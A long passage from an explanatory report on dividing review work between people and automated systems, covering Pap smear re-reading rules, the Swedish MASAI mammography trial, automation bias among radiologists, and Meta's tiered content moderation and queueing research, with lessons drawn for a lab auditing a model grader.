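There is even less evidence about individuals. At the legal maximum of 100 slides a day, one cytotechnologist needs 100 working days to read 10,000 slides. A supervisor who reassesses that person's limit after six months may have only about five discovered errors to consider, along with a record of how often the pathologist agreed about the slides the cytotechnologist flagged. Re-reading also uses scarce labour, because the slides count towards the re-reader's own daily limit, so finding four errors uses ten full days of someone's allowance.

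The law requires random selection, but the sample must also include women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Including more of these women finds more errors but distorts the estimate of the total. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 negative slides come from high-risk women and include 15 of the 50 missed abnormalities. A sample of 500 slides from each group would contain about nine abnormal slides, compared with about five in a simple random sample of 1,000. A laboratory that multiplied the number it found by ten would overestimate its missed abnormalities by almost 90%, unless it weighted the two groups by their true sizes.

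The assumption of 80% sensitivity is also generous. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a clinical trial with 25,124 slides and found that manual re-readers missed 73% of the abnormal slides. They found only 11, so the percentage is imprecise, but it was more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. Re-reading lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%. Likely reasons are that the abnormal slides left among the negatives are hard to spot, since someone has already missed them, and that the re-reader knows a colleague found nothing.

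At that sensitivity, the re-reader in the example would find one or two of the five abnormal slides. A laboratory that treated the re-read as perfect would estimate about 14 missed slides and a miss rate of 6%, when the true rate was 20%. Real laboratories seem to make this mistake. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger note that most US laboratories report sensitivities well above 95% from re-reading, but large blinded studies find around 80%. An AI lab that audits accepted answers should therefore mix in some it knows are faulty, to measure how many its auditors miss.

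### A quick look at every slide

The main alternative to a careful re-read of a few slides is a brief look at all of them. *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade* (Amaral, Santos and colleagues, 2003) compared the two on 2,750 smears that a Brazilian university laboratory had read as negative. One senior cytotechnologist looked at every smear for a minute, and another fully re-read a random tenth. Two pathologists then independently examined every smear, with a third joining when they disagreed, and found 84 abnormal. The quick look had caught 62 of these, including all six high-grade lesions. The full re-read had caught 6 of the 12 abnormal smears in its sample, and the other 72 were outside it.

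This is unusually good evidence because the pathologists also checked the slides that both methods had passed. However, the quick re-readers were well prepared. Each had at least 15 years' experience and two months' training in the method, and read no more than 40 slides, at the start of the day. Also, most of the abnormalities were borderline.

Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) followed 6,135 smears for a year in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, which shares two authors with the first study. Here the quick look came before the full reading. In *100% rapid rescreening for quality assurance in a quality control program*, a public health laboratory compared both kinds of re-read on 2,568 negative smears. Amaral and colleagues also give the counts from a 1995 study by Baker, Melcher and Smith.

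| Study | Abnormal smears found by a quick look at all | Found by a 10% re-read | Found by re-reading high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, Melcher and Smith | 161 | 26 | 24 |
| Amaral and colleagues | 62 | 6 | not tested |
| Tavares and colleagues | 132 | 7 | 32 |
| *100% rapid rescreening* | 34 | 0 | not compared |

The quick look covers ten times as many slides as the random 10% re-read, so it should find more errors, and errors found per hour is a fairer comparison. Tavares and colleagues report that the quick look took twice as long, which means it found about nine times as many errors per hour. Re-reading high-risk cases took as long as the quick look and found a quarter as many errors, but it still found more per hour than the random re-read.

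The average advantage is probably smaller. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies and found that quickly reviewing all negative slides catches 4.7 times as many missed abnormal slides as fully re-reading 10% of them, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones. In the example, quick review would catch about 19 of the 50 missed slides instead of 4. Quickly reviewing 10,000 slides at a minute each takes 167 hours, while fully re-reading 1,000 at the legal maximum of 12.5 an hour takes 80. That is about 9 hours per error found for quick review and about 20 for full re-reading.

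The quick look also creates work for experts. Arbyn and Schenck estimate that it wrongly flags 2.8% of sound slides, or about 280 in the example. If pathologists had to examine them all, much of the advantage could disappear, so a laboratory would want a cytotechnologist to recheck the flagged slides first.

Tavares and colleagues did the quick look first, which also solves the problem of the unreliable auditor. At the Montreal laboratory, one cytotechnologist spent 45 to 90 seconds on a slide before another, who did not know the result, read it in full. A slide went to a pathologist if either flagged it. Because the quick reader saw both abnormal and normal slides, the laboratory could measure how many abnormal slides the quick look missed and correct for it. If the quick look catches 65% of abnormal slides and finds 13 that the full reading missed, the full reading probably missed about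 20. The true number may be higher, since both readers are more likely to miss the same slides.

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used this method on 51,792 smears and estimated the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread is chance, because one person read only 281 smears, which would contain about nine abnormal ones. The study excluded high-risk smears because the laboratory sent them all to a pathologist, whatever the cytotechnologist thought.

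A cheaper check in the study, which needs no second reading, compares how often each cytotechnologist's slides turn out abnormal. In the first period, everyone with a sensitivity below 85% had an abnormal rate below 2.3%. But the correlation between sensitivity and abnormal rate fell from 0.83 to 0.28 in the second period, when the laboratory was doing better. Low flagging rates can point to poor raters when there are many errors to find, but they are little help in assessing a good team.

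By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England rapidly reviewed all negative slides, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. At least two Welsh laboratories mixed known abnormal slides in with these to test the reviewers.

### Objections to the rules

The most serious objection was that stricter rules would raise prices and keep poorer women from being screened. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992) simulated this effect. In the simulation, cutting the miss rate from 15% to 5% would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women, but only 11 after allowing for women deterred by higher prices. Under other published assumptions, the rules could greatly reduce cancer or greatly increase it. The concern about access was reasonable, since CDC says that most women who die of cervical cancer have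 never had a smear or have not had one in five years.

The assumed ten-percentage-point fall in the miss rate is also doubtful. If re-reading lowers the rate by less than one point, any large benefit would have to come from the other rules.

Regular screening makes a single miss less dangerous. CDC calculates that a laboratory with a 25% miss rate would overlook a lesion three years in a row only 1.6% of the time. This assumes the three errors are independent, which they may not be. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that three laboratories had called the smears of a Californian, Loretta Embree, normal over four years. A pathologist who re-examined her slides told her that at least three of those results should have been abnormal.

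Other critics thought the law unnecessary. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* argued that regulators could already have closed the worst laboratories under a 1967 law. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) reports that professional societies also opposed CLIA. They pointed out that none of the notorious "Pap mills" had their accreditation, and they preferred a rule requiring laboratories to seek it. Careless laboratories can ignore accreditation when it is voluntary. CLIA partly adopted the societies' idea by letting approved accreditation bodies inspect laboratories in place of the government.

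The laboratory industry called daily caps arbitrary because some people read faster than others. Personal limits only partly answer this objection, because a supervisor can set a slow reader's limit below 100 slides a day but cannot raise a fast reader's above it. There is little evidence for the exact number, but there is some for limiting workload. Arbyn, Schenck and colleagues (2003), in *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, found that rapid prescreeners caught fewer abnormal slides as their workload rose. R. Marshall Austin, then president of the American Society of Cytopathology, criticised much of the law but said in CAP Today's *Past now present with cytology PT* (2005) that the slide limits were probably its most significant improvement.

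Austin objected mainly to the proficiency test. New York had tested its cytology staff since the 1960s without consistently better outcomes than other states, and a 1999 study found little correlation between people's test scores and their error rates on re-read slides. Re-reading misses many errors, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

Consumer groups sued in 1993, arguing that the test was too easy. It was paced at 5 slides an hour, while the workload rule allowed 12.5, and the law called for testing under normal working conditions where practicable. A district court agreed with them, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1996 and let the government either justify the slower pace or write a new rule. In 2000, the government withdrew its proposal for a faster test. A rater who does well on an unhurried test may still do badly at production speed, so an AI lab should test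 raters at both speeds.

### Automated reading and HPV testing

The 10% re-read and the 100-slide cap were still in force in August 2026, but machines can now help to read slides. When re-reading negatives in the 2001 trial, an automated system called AutoPap missed 34% of abnormal slides and found 80, while people missed 73% and found 11. Results for automation in the first reading are mixed. According to *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, an early randomised study found almost twice as many cancers and severe precancers with automated assistance, but a later one found no difference.

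The federal rule requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they use such devices, so the manufacturer helps decide how people and machines share the work. State law can add further terms. A New York statute allows the state health department to raise the daily slide limit for laboratories that use approved technology. The department also prescribes which negative slides laboratories must re-examine, and may consider the patient's history and the cytotechnologist's experience. This approach is closer to the Swedish mammography trial, where the number of radiologists who read an image depended on a risk score, than to re-examining a flat 10% of slides.

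HPV testing has changed the first pass of screening because it detects the human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer, without anyone having to search a slide. *Efficacy of HPV based screening for prevention of invasive cervical cancer* (Ronco) pooled four European randomised trials that compared HPV testing with smear screening. Over a median of 6.5 years, women in the HPV groups had 40% fewer invasive cancers (95% interval 11% to 60%). Among women whose first test was negative, the reduction was 70%. This evidence is stronger than that from the re-reading studies because the trials counted cancers instead of abnormal slides.

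An HPV test also detects many infections that would clear without treatment. Where the HPV test comes first, laboratories therefore often use smears to sort the women who test positive, so cytotechnologists do the second check instead of the first. Dark Daily, a trade publication, reports that US laboratories handled about 55 million Pap tests a year in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that orders have since fallen.

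The 10% rule still applies only to smears that someone has read as negative, although the HPV test is now the first pass. If a woman's HPV test is negative and the laboratory makes no slide, there is nothing to re-read, and a false negative can go undetected until her next test.

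## The Swedish mammography trial

Unlike cervical screening, breast screening in most of Europe uses two radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, from the start. One reads a woman's mammogram for signs of cancer, and the other reads it again. If they disagree, or both are suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbiter usually decides whether to recall her for more tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* describes.

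The second reading finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They assume a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so the second reading takes about 45 hours for each extra cancer it finds.

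Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Radiologists in screening programmes like Germany's read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The workload will probably grow, because recent guidelines also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies.

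### How the trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second radiologist. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and 105,915 of them were included in the analysis. Unlike the tests of CoDoC, which used past records, this trial affected which women the clinic recalled.

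In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the image without them. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they always made the final decision.

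Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how sharply the scores separated the cases in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Scores of 1 to 9 covered 92% of the women but only 15% of the cancers. In the full trial, a second reading of every image in the AI group would have added about 23 cancers at the rate found in the meta-analysis. If 15% of those were in images scored 1 to 9, re-reading these roughly 49,000 images would have found only three or four. The true number could be higher, because cancers that a first reader misses are probably harder for the program to detect too. Even so, re-reading these images would be a poor use of nearly 1,000 hours.

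### The results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

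| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening required 44.2% fewer readings, including those at consensus meetings, and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, with interval cancers counted as missed, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

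MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.20 between the two groups. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly because the upper limit was just below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. There were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a 95% interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

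Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". Gommers and colleagues were more careful, writing that the trial was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59), but the researchers present these counts only descriptively.

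### Interval cancers as a delayed count of missed errors

If a cancer that a radiologist overlooked grows quickly enough, it appears later as an interval cancer, and a biopsy confirms it. Counting interval cancers therefore does not depend on another radiologist's opinion, but it takes years. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026.

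Many interval cancers are not reading mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. Some of the cancers in the second group had probably not yet appeared when the women were screened.

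The trial's 20% margin therefore gives much weaker assurance about reading mistakes than about interval cancers as a whole. If the Swiss proportion applies, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group were visible misses. If AI-supported reading had caused 17 more such misses, a rise of nearly 60%, total interval cancers would have risen by only about 18%, which is within the trial's 95% interval.

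Interval cancers also leave out slow-growing cancers that both readers missed. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, whether at screening or later. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, diagnosed or not. Chance would not usually produce a difference of 65, so the standard group probably had undiagnosed cancers similar to many of the extra ones found with AI.

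The next screening round may reveal some of them. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more of the lowest-grade type. Twelve of the extra cases were high-grade and likely to become invasive. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes that finding more in situ cancers at screening did not reduce the number diagnosed between rounds. Subtracting the invasive cancers from all those diagnosed between rounds leaves seven in situ cases in the AI group and four in the standard group, too few to draw a conclusion.

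### Routing did not find the extra cancers

Two radiologists read the score-10 images in the AI group, as under standard practice. Routing cut the number of readers from two to one for all other scored images. Removing a reader saves time, but there is no obvious reason it would help find 76 more cancers. Most of that gain must come from something else in the procedure, or partly from chance.

The marks may have helped, since they can direct a radiologist to a small tumour. The visible score may have helped too. Lång and colleagues wanted it to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in images with high ones. Another possible factor is the instruction to recall women in the top 1%, a group that contained 56% of the cancers found with AI in the interim analysis. Because the trial tested all of these together, it can't show how much each contributed.

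Earlier programs that marked suspicious areas had disappointing results and caused more false alarms. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which such a program detected 34% more in situ cancers, a difference that could have been due to chance, and no more invasive ones. In MASAI, by contrast, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

An AI lab could use a model grader to decide whether one or two physicians review an answer. If the grader's score is informative, this should save physician time. To improve detection too, the lab would probably have to show physicians which sentence looks wrong and test separately whether that helps.

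### Radiologists who follow a wrong score

Showing an expert the program's opinion can also do harm. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

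| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists answered incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so radiologists may be more careful in a clinic. But the effect is large enough that a lab should not count a physician who has seen the model grader's verdict as an independent check.

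Lång and colleagues saw no harmful bias of this kind in MASAI, because false alarms did not increase. Radiologists also rejected many high scores. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

This evidence is mostly about trusting high scores too much. Trusting low scores too much would lead to missed cancers, and the interval cancer result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in missed cancers. A radiologist who read only images scored 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours of work, and so would have little reason to doubt a low score.

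Reliance may also change over time. The interim analysis showed a 20% increase in cancers found, and the full trial showed 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues had warned that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance. A lab could measure over-reliance by attaching deliberately wrong scores to some answers with known faults and counting how many of those scores its physicians accept.

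Another option is to hide the program's output at first. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, neither the two readers nor the third who settled disagreements could see it. If they decided against recall but the program recommended it, two or three senior radiologists looked at the case again with the suspicious areas marked. Like the re-reading of negative smears, this checks cases that the first readers cleared, but they are selected by the program rather than at random. This arrangement keeps the first readers' judgments independent of the program but adds work for senior radiologists.

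### Whether it would work elsewhere

All the reading in MASAI took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The centre recalled few women by international standards, and the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

Three American radiologists raised further cautions in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval* (2026). Wendie Berg noted that the trial covered only one screening round, so its benefits may not last, and Stamatia Destounis also noted the lack of long-term data. Amy Patel questioned whether the results would apply to less experienced readers or in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and the program would have no second reading to eliminate.

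The score may also behave differently in another clinic. Transpara's developer calibrated it to give about 10% of mammograms a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% received one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier data to require a new threshold.

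Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. A lab that replaces its model grader should recheck its threshold before relying on the old division of work.

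### Leaving low-risk images to AI alone

At least one radiologist read each image in MASAI, so the trial does not show that a clinic can leave low-risk images unread. Gommers likewise says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing health-care professionals with AI.

The radiologist also had information the program lacked. In the interim analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women reported, such as a lump. A clinic that stopped reading these images would need another way to act on such reports.

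Past records suggest that few cancers would be missed. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of Norwegian examinations that an AI system scored as least suspicious. These included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 6,700 examinations. In 12 of the 107 cases, both radiologists had rated the image above 2 out of 5 for suspicion, so some of these cancers were not especially subtle. The same group included 625 interval cancers, but two radiologists had already missed those.

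A Spanish trial tested the idea on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy classed mammograms as normal, without human reading, if the program Transpara rated them low-risk. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same cases and no woman depended on the program alone.

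The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI. Detection can rise overall even if some cancers in the unread images are missed, as long as AI support finds more additional cancers in the others. A lab considering the same approach should therefore count errors in the unread group separately.

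The Spanish researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions before clinics leave images unread. Lång and colleagues had kept a radiologist in charge of every recall partly because the legal position of an AI system reading alone was uncertain.

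## Content moderation and its tiers of review

Social media platforms divide review between software and people on a far larger scale than any screening programme. In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Each reviewer would have had to read four million posts a month to cover them all. A delay of hours also matters more than in mammography, because people keep viewing a harmful post until someone removes it.

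### One post through five tiers

Suppose a man in Ethiopia posts a video on Facebook in which the leader of an armed group threatens a town. His caption, in Amharic, mocks the leader and warns residents to leave. A classifier checks the video first and gives it a middling score for incitement to violence.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook assigned posts to human reviewers around 2020. When a classifier flagged a post or a user reported it, the system created a job, recorded its language, region and suspected violation, and put it in a queue of similar jobs. The next free reviewer with the right listed skills, such as a language, took the most important job in the queue. That reviewer was often a generalist working for a contractor. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies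 that supplied reviewers to Facebook's owner, Meta.

The reviewer could clear the post, remove it or pass it on. If nobody on the queue could read Amharic, the system moved the post to a queue where somebody could. The third tier therefore consists of specialists in a language or in a policy area such as armed groups.

A specialist who understands a video's caption and has no doubt about the right decision may still have to pass the video on because they lack the authority to decide. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explains that some of Meta's rules are "escalation-only", meaning that only specialised in-house teams may apply them. One is the newsworthiness allowance, which lets Meta keep up a post that breaks its rules if the public interest is strong enough. Meta says it has not given such decisions to larger groups of reviewers because quality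 and consistency suffer.

The last tier is the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions. It can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes, so most of its influence comes from recommendations about the rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), by the end of 2025 the company had responded to 326 of these and had committed to adopting, or exploring whether it could adopt, 80% of them. The Board can affect many more decisions through recommendations than by settling individual cases, much as a physician can by writing a rubric.

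### Replacing contractors with AI review

Meta is now removing much of the second tier. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that in 2025 Meta began using language models to take posts out of the review queues when the models had high confidence that the posts broke no rule. That frees reviewers for harder posts, but they won't see any violations the models missed.

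In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years and give more enforcement work to AI (Meta, 2026). Its examples were repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would keep the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

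Meta compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently beats current methods, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). In early tests, Meta reports, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says that across its latest tests, the AI systems found 10% more violations than people and made 13% fewer mistakes.

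An average like this can hide a group of posts on which the AI does worse than people. Suppose people err equally often in every language. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people on 90% of posts and 50% more on the other 10%, its total is still 13% lower. The man in Ethiopia would want to know which group Amharic is in. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but that figure doesn't measure how well they judge posts in each language.

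Meta employees have complained about this kind of error. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told *The Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams have lost half their staff. Meta disputes this and points to its test results. There is little outside evidence. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise could partly reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the counts don't show how many takedowns were mistaken.

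Contractors have lost jobs too, although not always because of AI. A Barcelona company laid off 2,062 moderators in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

The human reviewers also produced training data. Meta trained its language models partly on people's past decisions in appeals, according to heise. With fewer people reviewing posts, Meta will have fewer fresh human verdicts on new slang or a new conflict. Writing as co-chairs of the Oversight Board in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits but called for regular audits of how the systems perform, so that people can help retrain them. An AI lab that replaces its generalist raters with a model grader will also need fresh human verdicts, and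 should set aside money for them before it lets the raters go.

### When cases arrive faster than specialists can decide them

Passing more posts to specialists helps only if the specialists can keep up. If a team decides 200 cases a day but receives 260, its backlog grows by 60 a day. After ten days, 600 cases are waiting and a new one waits three days for a decision. After thirty days, the wait is nine days. Hiring enough people at day ten to decide 260 cases a day would stop the growth but leave the 600 cases waiting. To clear them in another ten days, the team would have to decide 320 a day.

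Waiting for a specialist makes each decision less valuable. If a post gets half of its remaining views each day, it has had 87.5% of its total views by the end of the third day. A specialist who removes it then does the same amount of work but prevents only an eighth of the harm.

Long waits can occur even when a team has enough hours to do its work. Facebook built a program called QUEST to simulate its queues before changing them. In one example, reviewers in Texas had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Moving another queue to them raised the work by about 3%, to 1,653 hours. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Posts arrive in bursts, and the reviewers now had only 7 spare hours to absorb them, down from 59. A lab that books its physicians for every available hour should expect similar delays whenever a new model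 produces a burst of doubtful answers.

A platform can reduce the damage by changing the order of review. Makhijani and colleagues describe ranking jobs by the number of bad experiences a review is likely to prevent, relative to the time it takes. They estimate that number from predicted views and the severity of the suspected violation. For urgent reports, they tested a score that is the sum of the job's probability of needing escalation and a term that grows as the job waits. When they gave waiting time more weight, fewer jobs missed their deadlines, but escalated jobs took longer.

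Strict ranking can also leave some queues untouched, because reviewers who can work on several queues always take jobs from a more important one. Facebook simulated reserving 40% of reviewers' choices for one group of queues, and found that strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but reserving choices did better when there were more reviewers.

### Balancing three losses

Besides ordering the review queue, a platform must decide which posts should enter it. Lykouris and Weng treat this as a deferral problem in which the downside of asking a person grows with the length of the queue.

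In their model, every post does some amount of harm in each period it stays up, and that amount is negative if the platform is better off with the post. The software has access only to the post's type, such as its language and topic, while a human reviewer discovers the actual harm. When a post arrives, the software decides whether to keep it up and whether to send it for review. If it sends the post for review, its decision about keeping the post up stands until a reviewer reaches it. The software also chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next.

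Moderation can fail in three ways. The platform may misclassify a whole type of post because it has too few human verdicts on that type. Even with enough verdicts, it will misjudge some individual posts that nobody reviews. When it sends a post for review, a wrong initial decision does harm until the reviewer reaches the post.

Platforms commonly send a post to people if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. The following invented figures show how this can go wrong:

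| Type of post | Possible costs per period | Average cost | Decision without review | Expected loss per period without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude jokes | +0.1 or −0.1, equally likely | 0 | Keep or remove | 0.05 |
| War footage | +3 (30% of posts) or −2 (70%) | −0.5 | Keep | 0.90 |

If the thresholds are −0.2 and 0.2, people review the jokes and the software handles the footage. Yet reviewing the footage prevents 18 times as much loss as reviewing the jokes, because a mistake about footage is serious in either direction. Fixed thresholds also send the same kinds of posts to reviewers regardless of workload, so the queue overflows on election night and reviewers sit idle on a quiet Sunday.

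Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, compares the loss from leaving a post unreviewed with the number of similar posts already waiting. It sends a post for review when

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*,

where *r* is the expected loss per period without review, *ℓ* is the number of periods for which people view the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type in the queue. The weight *β* is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With two types and a lifetime of 200 periods, *β* is 1/20. BACID then admits war footage as long as no more than nine such posts are waiting (0.05 × 0.90 × 200 = 9). It admits a joke only when no other joke is waiting. Reviewers take the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, after an adjustment for how quickly they can review each type.

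The queue length works like the shadow price in the example of the 500 physician reviews, except that it changes by the minute. Nobody has to forecast how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be at work.

Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on BACID's regret, its average extra loss compared with a benchmark that knows arrivals and staffing in advance. The limit grows with the square root of the posts' lifetime, so it roughly doubles if posts live four times as long. Using only software, or sending every post to people, can produce regret that grows in direct proportion to the lifetime, so it can quadruple over the same change. The first policy leaves the reviewers idle, and the second makes the queue so long that posts expire before anyone reads them. They also show that no fixed, deterministic rule can avoid square-root growth in every setting.

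This first version assumes the platform already knows how costs vary within each type. When it has to learn them from reviews, it can fail to learn about some types at all. In one of the paper's examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have much shorter lifetimes. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. With no verdicts on videos, the software estimates their average cost as zero and keeps them all up.

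The remedy is a separate queue for types of posts that the software has too little data on. The queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. A lab could copy this by reserving a few physician reviews each week for the kinds of answers that experts have judged least often, even if its model grader's confidence on them seems high.

The model's guarantees hold only if reviewers always correctly determine how harmful a post is. A lab could not assume this of its experts, since physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. The model also assumes that a post gets the same number of views in every period, so it understates the harm from delayed review when most views come in the first hours.

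### Extra review for important accounts

Meta's cross-check programme instead allocated specialist time according to who was posting. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* used documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, to reveal how the programme worked. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, which published its opinion in 2022.

Meta kept lists of accounts that included government leaders, celebrities and business partners. When software or a reviewer found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it at once. If the user was on a list, the post stayed up until more people had reviewed it. Late in 2021, Meta also began selecting posts from any user for extra review, based on what the posts contained.

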